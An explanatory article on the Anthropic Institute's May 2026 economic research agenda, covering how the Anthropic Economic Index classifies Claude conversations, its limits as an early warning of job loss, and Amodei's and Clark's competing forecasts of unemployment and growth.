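# The Anthropic Institute's economic research agenda of May 2026: AI, mass unemployment and productivity growth

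## What the agenda asks about the economy

The Anthropic Institute is a research body inside Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. It studies how AI affects the economy, security and society. On 7 May 2026 the Institute published a research agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), which lists the questions it wants to answer. The first part covers AI's effects on the economy, about which economists disagree more than usual. Some expect AI to put many people out of work, some expect faster growth than any on record, and others expect slow, modest effects.

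### Who runs the Institute

Anthropic announced the Institute on 11 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). It combined three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of AI systems' abilities; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The teams had about 30 people in total at the start, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and former Bloomberg reporter, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit.

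In its launch statement, Anthropic named two economists among the founding hires. Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, leads the work on "transformative" AI, meaning AI capable enough to change how the whole economy works. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economic research with the training of models. Peter McCrory heads the economics team. Chad Jones, known for work on economic growth theory, has since joined Anthropic on leave from Stanford, as Tiku reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026).

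The Institute wrote the agenda with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and expects its research to inform the Trust's decisions. The Trust is a small group of outsiders who hold no shares in the company but can elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* justifies the arrangement by externalities, the good and bad effects of a sale on people who took no part in it. For example, an office worker might lose their job after their employer buys Claude, without having had a say in the purchase. Anthropic counts "large-scale economic disruption" among the externalities it worries about. When Vas Narasimhan, the latest director appointed by the Trust, joined the board, Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now formed a majority. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, chair of the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, and Anthropic says he will also advise on the economic research.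 When Anthropic set up the Trust, it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and it let sufficiently large majorities of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### The questions

The agenda covers four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI in research and development. The economic questions fall under economic diffusion, in four groups.

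The first questions are about the adoption of AI and its diffusion, or spread, across tasks, firms, sectors and countries. The Institute asks what happens to the structure of industries if a team of three can do what once took 300. It also raises the opposite possibility, that firms that can centralize knowledge more easily will grow larger and have more reason to watch their workers. Finally, it asks whether AI spreads as earlier general purpose technologies did, quickly where profit margins are high and slowly where most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

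In the group on productivity and growth, the Institute mainly asks how AI will affect the rate of innovation and productivity growth across the economy. It also asks how to spread the gains, and when having AI agents negotiate for people makes markets work better and more fairly.

In its questions on broad labor market impacts, the Institute asks whether AI companies, acting as an industry and with government, have tools to speed up or slow down the spread of AI sector by sector, and whether using them would clearly benefit the public. It compares these tools to the "dials", such as interest rates, that central banks use to restrain inflation. It also asks how employment will change in different parts of the economy, and what new jobs could appear as AI takes over old tasks.

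The last group of questions concerns the future of jobs and workplaces. Paralegals, junior analysts and junior developers learn their profession by doing its simpler work. The Institute asks how anyone will become an expert if AI does that work, and where a field will find experienced judgment in twenty or thirty years. It also asks what people should study now, how much influence workers have over the changes, and what would give people meaning if paid work became less central to their lives.

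The Anthropic Institute wrote that it wants better models of what AI may do to society, and it named "job loss, unprecedented economic growth, or other effects" as possible results. The list is open-ended and does not treat job loss and growth as mutually exclusive. A Russian-language news report, The Insider's *НИИ Anthropic будет изучать влияние ИИ на экономику, безопасность*, presented the economic part more starkly, as a question of whether AI will bring mass unemployment or unprecedented productivity growth. The agenda does not use the phrase "mass unemployment", and it forecasts neither job loss nor growth. The Institute calls it a "living agenda" that it will revise as evidence accumulates.

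In the launch statement, Anthropic called it a core conviction that AI development is accelerating, and predicted far more dramatic progress within two years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent, possibly within five years. Thompson put that forecast to Clark in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* (2026). Clark disagreed, arguing that society can choose otherwise and that large changes in employment take a long time to work through an economy.

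### The economic terms, and why growth and job loss can coincide

Economists who study AI usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper for small businesses, for example, enters invoices, matches them against bank statements, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner. If software enters the invoices on its own, that is automation, because the work passes from labor to capital. If AI marks the entries that do not match and the bookkeeper sorts them out in one hour instead of three, that is augmentation, because a person still performs the task. Checking the software's entries is a new task.

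The same AI product can augment one worker and displace another. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI Toward Augmenting Workers* (2026) describes a Harvard forum where the economist Jason Furman asked McCrory whether an AI model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it was both, since the model would help Furman and the assistant would lose the job.

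Labor productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. A bookkeeper who used to serve 10 clients in a 40-hour week and now serves 16 has become 60 percent more productive by this measure. Some of that gain may simply reflect more spending on software and computers. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. In the standard accounting,

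growth of output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour).

Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income (the labor share), and capital receives about 40 percent. If output per hour grows by 3 percent and capital per hour by 5 percent, the extra capital accounts for 2 percentage points of the growth in output per hour (0.4 × 5) and total factor productivity (TFP) for 1. Labor productivity and TFP can diverge, and recently they have. In a June 2026 podcast interview that The Transcript Desk published as *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, McCrory described US labor productivity growth as modestly strong and said that TFP gave the opposite signal.

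Automation directly affects the labor share. When software takes over invoice entry, the money clients paid for that work goes to the software's owner or stays with the clients through lower prices. The labor share falls unless new tasks or higher pay for the remaining ones make up the difference.

The unemployment rate is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by everyone who is either working or looking. This makes it an unreliable stand-in for the number of jobs, though people often use it as one. Suppose 96 people in a small town work and 4 are looking, a rate of 4 percent, and then five bookkeepers lose their jobs. If all five look for new work, the rate rises to 9 percent. If all five retire or give up looking, it rises only to 4.2 percent (4 out of 95), though the town has 91 jobs in both cases. The Windfall Trust therefore argued in *The AI labs measure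 how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* that hiring and labor force participation might reveal disruption better than unemployment does, because many of the people affected would leave the workforce or never enter it. Neither the unemployment rate nor the number of jobs changes when a bookkeeper loses one job and soon finds another, perhaps for less pay.

Total output is the number of workers multiplied by the average amount each produces, so it can rise even as people lose work. Suppose 100 bookkeepers serve 1,000 clients, and AI raises the number each can serve from 10 to 16. If lower prices bring the number of clients up to 1,200, the trade needs only 75 bookkeepers. AI has then raised output by 20 percent and cut employment by 25 percent. If the number of clients had doubled to 2,000, the trade would have needed 125 bookkeepers, and AI would have created jobs in it. The effect on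 employment therefore depends largely on how strongly demand responds to lower prices, and on whether bookkeepers who lose their jobs find work elsewhere.

Growth can continue despite high unemployment if enough of the income that no longer goes to wages returns as spending. Otherwise, too few people could buy the extra output, and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) lists sufficient demand among the conditions for very fast growth. The income lost from wages goes to the owners of capital, who may spend or invest it, and governments may tax it and pay it out again.

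In September 2026 the economics team released Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of growth and unemployment in the US economy in 2030. Unemployment in the model stays within its historical range as long as AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate. In the most extreme scenario, which NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) summarizes, output grows at more than seven times its current pace while nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. These figures follow from assumptions and are not predictions, but they show that the Institute's economists treat very fast growth and heavy job loss as parts of one scenario.

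### Research from inside the company

The Institute reports "early evidence that jobs like software engineering are changing radically" and says that Anthropic's internal economy has started to shift. It promises to publish more detailed data, more often, from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's recurring releases on which work tasks people use Claude for. It also promises a monthly survey on how AI affects people's work and what they expect, and a description of how AI tools have sped up work at Anthropic. The Institute will try to be "an early warning signal for significant change and disruption".

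Anthropic argues that useful research on AI's economic effects requires close contact with the most advanced systems, as it had already argued about AI safety research. Its reason is that the Institute has "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The most obvious example is the record of what people and firms ask Claude to do, which no national statistics office collects. Another is its own employees' experience of using new models early and heavily. Clark said in June that he expected the wider economy eventually to look like what he saw inside the company.

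Usage data is valuable but incomplete. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI until May 2026, told Tiku that one cannot tell from usage data whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker; one has to watch a company redesign its workflow. Generalizing from Anthropic's staff to everyone else is less reliable, because few workplaces suit AI tools better than a software company whose staff build them. The economist Benjamin Moll suspects, according to Fortune, that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry.

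Another objection is that Anthropic sells the product whose effects it is studying. Since November 2026 it has also had to answer to public shareholders. Linford's *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (2026) reports that its shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on the first day of trading. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, compared economists at AI companies to a climate researcher at Exxon, who could not expect to publish freely. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company after complaining that the research team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

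It is less clear which way the interest would bias the results. A finding that Claude makes workers more productive helps to sell it, and a finding that it destroys jobs invites regulation and public anger. But alarming forecasts also make the product look powerful, and in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (2025), Albergotti noted critics who accuse Anthropic of using safety concerns to raise its valuation. Readers therefore cannot correct for the bias by adjusting every number in the same direction. The company also does not seem to require its economists to take a single position. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026), Lichtenberg reported McCrory's account of why the job losses that Amodei warns of had not appeared.

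The harder worry is that a company could publish accurate figures but withhold the awkward ones. Carson says that former academics have sent him papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish, though he declined to name the firms. Under the plan in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic has committed $200 million to outside research on preparing for AI's economic effects. This allows more people to do the research, but the money still comes from Anthropic, and the fund does not by itself give outsiders access to the company's internal data. Clark's proposal goes further. He said in June that the public should have a say in what information leaves an AI laboratory, and that the law should eventually require companies to disclose it.

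## The Anthropic Economic Index and the promise of an early warning

Anthropic launched the Economic Index, a set of reports and public datasets, in February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Government researchers can ask bookkeepers in a survey whether they use AI, while Anthropic can count how many of the previous week's conversations were about matching invoices. Whether such counts can warn of job losses depends a good deal on how Anthropic produces them.

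### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* They applied it to a million conversations from one week in December 2024, all from free accounts and individual subscriptions. Later editions changed parts of the method but kept its core.

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper in Ohio pastes a month of bank transactions and a list of invoices into Claude and asks which entries don't match. Claude finds six. The bookkeeper points out that two of them are refunds, asks for a corrected list, and then asks for a polite reminder to a client who hasn't paid.

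If this conversation is sampled, it goes to Clio, a system in which Claude models read conversations instead of human analysts. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, a model first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The bookkeeper's exchange becomes something like "matching bank transactions to invoices for a small business", with no names or amounts.

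A small Claude model then decides whether the conversation might involve an occupational task, as this one does. The filter is loose, so a conversation about planning one's own meals can pass because dietitians plan meals for a living. In the first dataset, 23 percent of the conversations that passed had nothing to do with work.

Next, Claude matches the conversation to a task in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which describes nearly 20,000 tasks. There were too many for the model to read at once, so the researchers had Claude arrange them as a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude picks the best branch at each level. The bookkeeper's conversation might go from business and finance to keeping accounts, and from there to reconciling records. Each conversation gets only one task, so the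 reminder to the client isn't counted. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar results.

O\*NET links each task to one or more occupations. If three occupations share the task of reconciling records, a conversation about that task counts as a third of a conversation for each.

Claude also sorts the conversation into one of five patterns, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation.

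| Pattern | Counts as | What the bookkeeper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Ask for the mismatches, take the list and leave |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Paste in each new error message until the file imports correctly |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Correct the list and ask for another version |
| Learning | Augmentation | Ask how accountants treat refunds |
| Validation | Augmentation | Match the entries without help and ask Claude to check them |

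The invented conversation is task iteration, which counts as augmentation. If Claude had recognized the refunds itself, the bookkeeper would have had nothing to correct, and the same work would probably have counted as automation. A better model can therefore raise the automation figure without any change in who does the bookkeeping. The first dataset was 57 percent augmentation and 43 percent automation. Handa and colleagues noted that the true share of augmentation might be higher, because people may rework Claude's answers after they leave the chat.

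Since September 2025 Anthropic has also broken down Claude.ai use by country and US state, so this conversation would count in Ohio's figures. A privacy rule limits which tasks appear in the results. In the first paper, a task had to come up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and judged that 86 percent had been given an acceptable O\*NET task. In another 150, they judged that 90.7 percent had been given the best of the five patterns. With so few examples, the true figure for tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 91 percent. The conversations were also unusual because they all came from users who had sent feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows its staff to read. A larger test of Clio used 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, while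 guessing would have got 5 percent right, but broad categories are easier to identify than individual tasks.

Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues relied on several filters in a row and found no private information in the final output from 5,000 conversations. Outside researchers have since challenged these protections in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. This matters for the promise of more detailed data because the figures most useful for a warning would concern small groups, such as paralegals in one state, which are the hardest to keep anonymous.

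### From a weekly sample to a wider index

The first paper left out business customers, including every firm that used the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues added API traffic in September 2025, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They classed 77 percent of it as automation, compared with about half of the use on Claude.ai, the chat product. Much of the gap arises because firms use the API in programs that run with nobody there to discuss the results, such as one that sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight.

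In January 2026 Anthropic expanded the index with measures it calls economic primitives. It used them to estimate the complexity of a task, the skills of the user and the AI, the freedom the user gives Claude, whether Claude succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, study or private life. Anthropic's *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (2026) presents them as a leading indicator of economic effects.

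The fifth edition followed on 24 March 2026, according to PPC Land, and covered a million conversations from one week in February. In it, Anthropic said it wanted to understand the economic effects as early as possible so that researchers and policymakers would have time to prepare. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reported that experienced users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers at comparable tasks. They were also less likely to give Claude an instruction without further input.

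Use of Claude.ai did not shift steadily toward automation over these editions. Augmentation made up 57 percent of conversations in the first sample and 52 percent in November 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. It rose slightly in February 2026. This is weak evidence that people are staying involved in their tasks, because by then the most automated work was moving from the chat window to the API and Anthropic's agent products.

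### The promise and the June 2026 edition

In the May agenda, Anthropic promised to publish more detailed Index data more often, along with monthly survey results. The survey had already started on 22 April. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Announcing the Anthropic Economic Index Survey* (2026), the company invites a small random group of Claude users each month to an interview run by its AI interviewing tool. Anthropic argued that official labor statistics describe what has already happened, often after a delay, and that workers' own accounts could reveal a change sooner. Although the interviews were monthly, the plan set no monthly release date for the results, which were to appear in future Index reports and other briefs.

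The June 2026 edition provided much of the promised detail. Earlier editions each drew on a seven-day sample. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which lets it track usage by the hour, and it released data by month, with chat and Cowork separate from the API. Cowork, like the programming tool Claude Code, is an agent product, in which Claude carries out long, multi-step tasks instead of answering one message at a time. Anthropic said that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI.

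The finer sampling picks up sudden changes. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on 16 April they dropped sharply. This is the best available evidence that the system can register an economic event within a day. But the deadline was known in advance, and the public learned of the spike about two months later.

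A new classifier labels what each conversation produces. Explanations made up 17 percent of the output in chat and Cowork, and documents and reports made up 15 percent. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same mid-sized model, Sonnet, so its heavier use of the most capable models can't explain the whole gap.

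This may be the most useful finding in the edition for an early warning. An article written in 13 rounds and one written from a single instruction would look alike in a table of tasks, but the second takes much less of a person's time. But Anthropic also found that conversations on tasks from better-paid occupations used more computing power and more human turns, about 1.5 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third. Anthropic read this as closer to augmentation than displacement. That is reasonable for chat and Cowork, where it made the comparison, but the heaviest delegation happens in Claude Code and the API.

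### What Claude users expect

The same edition contained the first results of the monthly survey, from about 9,700 people whose answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person between mid-May and early June and calculated the share that were automated.

Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, now and in a year. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for next year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. The expected increase was about the same in every kind of occupation. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked what AI would never manage, they tended to mention judgment, context and dealing with people.

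Ten percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. Anthropic noted that this is slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the United States, although its respondents were mostly knowledge workers in steady jobs, who usually face less risk than average. They were more worried about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60 percent. These are opinions, and people may find it easier to imagine a colleague's dismissal than their own. Still, the agenda singles out the prospects of junior staff, so a rise in this figure from month to month would be worth knowing about.

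The people who delegated most to Claude were the most likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding new work, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more. Anthropic could not rule this out, but the result barely changed when it took account of how long people had used Claude, a rough stand-in for enthusiasm. Delegation may also benefit those who do it while reducing the need for their colleagues. For example, a freelance designer who finishes projects twice as fast has good reason to be optimistic, even if another designer loses commissions as a result. The survey did not measure such effects on others.

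The sample limits what anyone can conclude. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent were women. Anthropic invited users at random, but they decided whether to answer. Anthropic also dropped everyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which reduces noise but may exclude people who stopped using Claude because they lost the job they used it for.

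In an earlier survey of 81,000 Claude users, from December 2025, many said they felt more productive and also feared displacement. A monthly survey should also measure how fast such views change, once it has at least two rounds of results.

### What has appeared since June

No second round of survey results seems to have appeared since the June edition, although on the announced schedule the survey would have reached its eighth month by November 2026. In mid-November, the Index's public dashboard still gave 26 June 2026 as the date of its last update. In late November, the economics team's page, where Anthropic features its recent work, listed no new edition of the Index. Anthropic could have added a small dataset without mentioning it in either place, but that would have done little to warn the public.

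Anthropic published a good deal of other economic research in those months. Besides the scenario model, its economists released an index of which physical tasks robots can do and an experiment in which Claude agents traded with one another. In October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior roles made up a smaller share of the company's technical openings, and suggested that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. On 5 November the company released a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic published interviews with people at 58 client companies.

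Some of these studies are more informative about jobs than the Index, but each is a single study of a different subject, so a reader cannot compare them to see whether anything has changed since the summer. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise of more detail but, so far, not its promise to publish more often. The January, March and June editions came two or three months apart, and then at least five months passed without another. The US government publishes its jobs report every month, usually within days of the month's end. An index published less often than the official figures can hardly give warning ahead of them, however often Anthropic collects the data.

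There may be good reasons for the gap. The team had to rebuild its methods for agent products, and a monthly series with badly tested classifiers could raise false alarms. Anthropic said in June that it samples conversations every day, so it presumably has the data for the missing months and could still publish them.

### Why usage is a poor guide to employment

Even a monthly Index would cover only one company's customers, and Handa and colleagues acknowledged that users of other AI products probably differ from Claude's. If conversations about contract review doubled in one month, law firms might be handing more work to AI, or several large firms might have switched to Claude from a competitor, in which case nothing would have changed for their paralegals. The API figures are narrower still because they include only requests sent directly to Anthropic, and so leave out firms that buy access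 to Claude through another company's cloud service.

The mix of products and customers also keeps changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of personal requests on Claude.ai rose from 35 to 42 percent, The Decoder reported. The average value of the tasks, measured by US wages in the corresponding occupations, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic explained this as normal adoption, in which programmers come first and later users ask about sports scores and home repairs, though it could also look like AI moving into lower-paid work. Coding was also moving from the chat product to the API, so data from Claude.ai alone could give the false impression that programmers were losing interest in AI.

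Most of the published figures are shares of use, which makes this problem worse. If half of all conversations concern programming, and programming conversations then double while all others triple, programming's share falls to 40 percent. The doubling matters more than the falling share for a forecast of jobs. Anthropic has commercial reasons not to publish totals. Tamkin and colleagues noted that competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data.

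If Claude mislabels about one task in seven but does so consistently, a real trend will still be visible. If Anthropic changes the classifier or the model behind it, however, a jump in the figures may come from the new labels. The fixed list of tasks is a more serious limitation. O\*NET has no entry for work that AI has only just created, such as supervising a group of agents, so the Index is better at detecting old tasks that AI takes over than new ones that people are given. Handa and colleagues replied that Clio can also group conversations without a fixed list, which should let it detect new kinds of work.

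All of this matters more because usage does not have to move closely with employment. Two accounting firms could look identical in the Index because each has tripled the number of invoices it processes with Claude. One might have won new clients and kept all its staff, while the other has the same clients as before and has stopped replacing bookkeepers who leave.

The November interviews suggest that firms like the second are common. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Only two of the 58 companies had eliminated a role and dismissed someone because of automation, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study. Two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors, and one financial company had let go of well over a hundred data processors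 and developers abroad. All 58 were Anthropic customers, and the researchers did not choose them at random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The researchers learned of these decisions by asking the companies, and could not have found them by counting conversations.

Heavy use of AI can also leave employment unchanged. A manager in the same study complained that employees walked their dogs in the ten hours a week that AI saved them. Their conversations with AI would look like highly productive automation, but the employer got no extra work and had no reason to cut staff.

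Anthropic does not dispute the main point. In June, it wrote that "usage data only carries so much information" and that the economic effects would ultimately show up in employment and productivity statistics as well as in its logs. It argues that AI will probably have its earliest effects where it does the most work, so economists can at least use the Index to decide where to look. That is a good argument for using the Index as a guide to where effects may appear, but it only partly supports the claim of an early warning, because knowing where AI is in use is not enough to predict when employers there will start to hire fewer people. When Anthropic released the scenario model in September, it described the Index as a measure of how people use AI "right now".

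The company has also tried to measure AI's effects on jobs more directly by combining sources. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares what AI could do in each occupation with what people already use Claude for at work, a measure called observed exposure. Its economists proposed tracking the gap between the two as it narrows. The survey and interviews add workers' and managers' accounts of their own firms.

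### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has also released usage data, which have some of the same weaknesses. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, OpenAI compared how individuals, businesses and its own employees use its chatbot and its programming agent, Codex. In the previous month, 98 percent of OpenAI's employees had used Codex, compared with 17 percent of users in other organizations and 1 percent of individual users. OpenAI also estimated how long each request would have taken a person. Within six months, the share of individual users who had submitted at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2 to 26 percent.

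This last measure is arguably a better sign of coming change than a list of tasks, because a person who hands over a full day's work is using AI differently from one who asks for help with a paragraph. But it depends on a model's guess about human working time. OpenAI's main measure was tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Windfall Trust objected that agents use more tokens per request without necessarily finishing more work. The same objection applies to Anthropic's June comparison of occupations by token use.

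The two companies' figures are also hard to combine. OpenAI counts tokens and active users, while Anthropic mostly reports shares of conversations, and a firm that switches between them appears as growth in one dataset and decline in the other. If all the large providers used the same task labels and published totals, much of this confusion would go away. The agenda raises the question of whether transparency rules could let people outside the AI companies study real use, but it doesn't propose a standard.

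### What a warning would look like

Handa and colleagues suggested watching the usage data for occupations where AI use spreads to more and more tasks without leveling off, because the whole job might then be at risk and not just parts of it. In the first sample, about 36 percent of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only 4 percent had it in three quarters or more. The Decoder reported that around 49 percent met the lower threshold in the March 2026 edition. But a larger dataset would by itself raise that number, because rare tasks would be more likely to reach the minimum count.

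For the bookkeepers, several changes occurring together would be more convincing. Use would spread from matching invoices to chasing payments and preparing accounts. The same tasks would move from conversations to the API, and each finished piece of work would take fewer human turns. Total volume would also have to rise, because otherwise the shift might only mean that existing customers had changed products.

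The interviews suggest looking first at outsourced work. Firms can easily hand a contractor's tasks to AI because they have already written down exactly what they want done. If API requests for data processing grew in the United States while Claude use for the same tasks fell in countries that do this work for American firms, that would be a reason to investigate whether AI was replacing the contractors. It would not be proof, because the contractors might have switched to another AI product.

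Confirmation has to come from employers, whose job advertisements and payroll records would show reduced hiring before unemployment rose. Those records can be linked to AI use. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, compared firms that spend heavily on AI with similar firms that adopted it more slowly, and found that headcount at the heavy users grew by 10 to 12 percent relative to the others. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard replied that growing firms may spend more on everything, including AI. Linked data can therefore leave the cause unclear, but they would at least distinguish an accounting firm that is expanding from one that has stopped hiring.

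Anthropic could do something similar with its business customers if they agreed to share staff numbers, and publish the results for groups of firms large enough to protect each firm's data. It could also say in advance what it would treat as a warning, such as a sustained fall in hiring among the heaviest users in one occupation. The agenda does not name any statistic whose change would count as one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap since June means that Anthropic has seen nothing alarming or has not published what it has seen.

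## The case that AI will put many people out of work

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment from AI comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He did not expect a slump, and thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 percent a year while a fifth of people had no job.

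According to Axios, Amodei and others feared that employers would stop advertising new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally give existing jobs to AI agents, so the public would notice late. That September, Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) reported that all 20 chief executives the outlet had spoken to privately said they were scaling back their hiring ambitions. This is weak evidence, since executives may have reasons other than AI to hire less.

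The two numbers in Amodei's forecast imply different amounts of job loss. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) make up about 62 percent of US employment. Suppose one in five of these jobs is entry-level. If half of those entry-level jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to about 10 percent. If all of them disappeared, it would still reach only about 16 percent. Unemployment of 20 percent would therefore require heavy losses among experienced staff or in other kinds of work.

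### How Amodei changed the forecast

Amodei repeated the range of one to five years on television in November 2025, but added that the scale and timing were hard to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. He gave his full argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He also said that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, contrary to a common misreading.

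By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. At an event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

He drew on two older ideas, Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox. Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If AI does a share *a* of a job in almost no time and a person must still do the rest, output per person can rise to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level. That limit is 10 times if AI does 90 percent of the job and 100 times if it does 99 percent. The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines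 became more efficient, because cheaper power increased demand.

If AI did 90 percent of the bookkeeping, a bookkeeper who now serves 10 clients could serve 100, and the trade would need ten times as much business to keep everyone employed. It seems very unlikely that small firms would want that much more bookkeeping, though demand for software might grow that much.

At the same event, Amodei warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg pointed out that this speed weakens the hopeful part of the answer, because workers need time to retrain and markets need time to find new demand.

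A month later Amodei was gloomier again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant, enduring job loss whatever anyone did, perhaps because it replicates human thinking so broadly. He gave no percentage or date. Anthropic likewise wrote in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from the same month, that it could not say how much displacement to expect. Amodei's newer claim is harder to test than the one from 2025. It is also more serious, because unemployment can reach 15 percent and fall again within a few years, whereas enduring job loss means many people never get back to work.

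### Clark on experience and junior work

Jack Clark's argument rests on weaker assumptions. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he explains that Anthropic is hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". A senior researcher with a good idea used to need a large team to run the experiments. Claude now does much of that work, which makes the idea more valuable and the team less so. Clark expects that AI might bring both growth far above trend and a jump in unemployment normally seen only in a recession.

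In the June podcast interview that The Transcript Desk published, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, divided a job into deciding what to do, doing it and evaluating the result. This helps explain why junior staff would be vulnerable, because AI has advanced fastest at doing the work, and that is how they usually spend most of their time. Clark added that nine Claude agents can be very effective if a researcher gives each a different area to study, but tend toward formulaic research if nobody directs them.

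This could hurt a generation of graduates even if AI never becomes a general substitute for people. But senior staff may not keep their advantage. McCrory expects models to have better intuitions about economic research soon, and Clark called AI's capacity for real creativity the "big wild card".

Anthropic's own hiring only partly fits Clark's account. Its October study found that junior roles made up a smaller share of technical openings. But in June, Clark had described a "barbell", with more senior experts, more juniors who are comfortable using AI, and fewer people in between. If other employers follow that pattern, mid-level staff are at greater risk than graduates who know how to use AI.

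### The argument as premises

Amodei's January essay contains the fuller case. It comes down to four claims:

- AI is becoming a substitute for human thinking in general, whereas earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks.
- AI improves across many occupations at once, so people who lose one kind of job have few similar jobs to move to.
- AI spreads faster than people can retrain.
- AI will also be able to do most of the new work that it creates.

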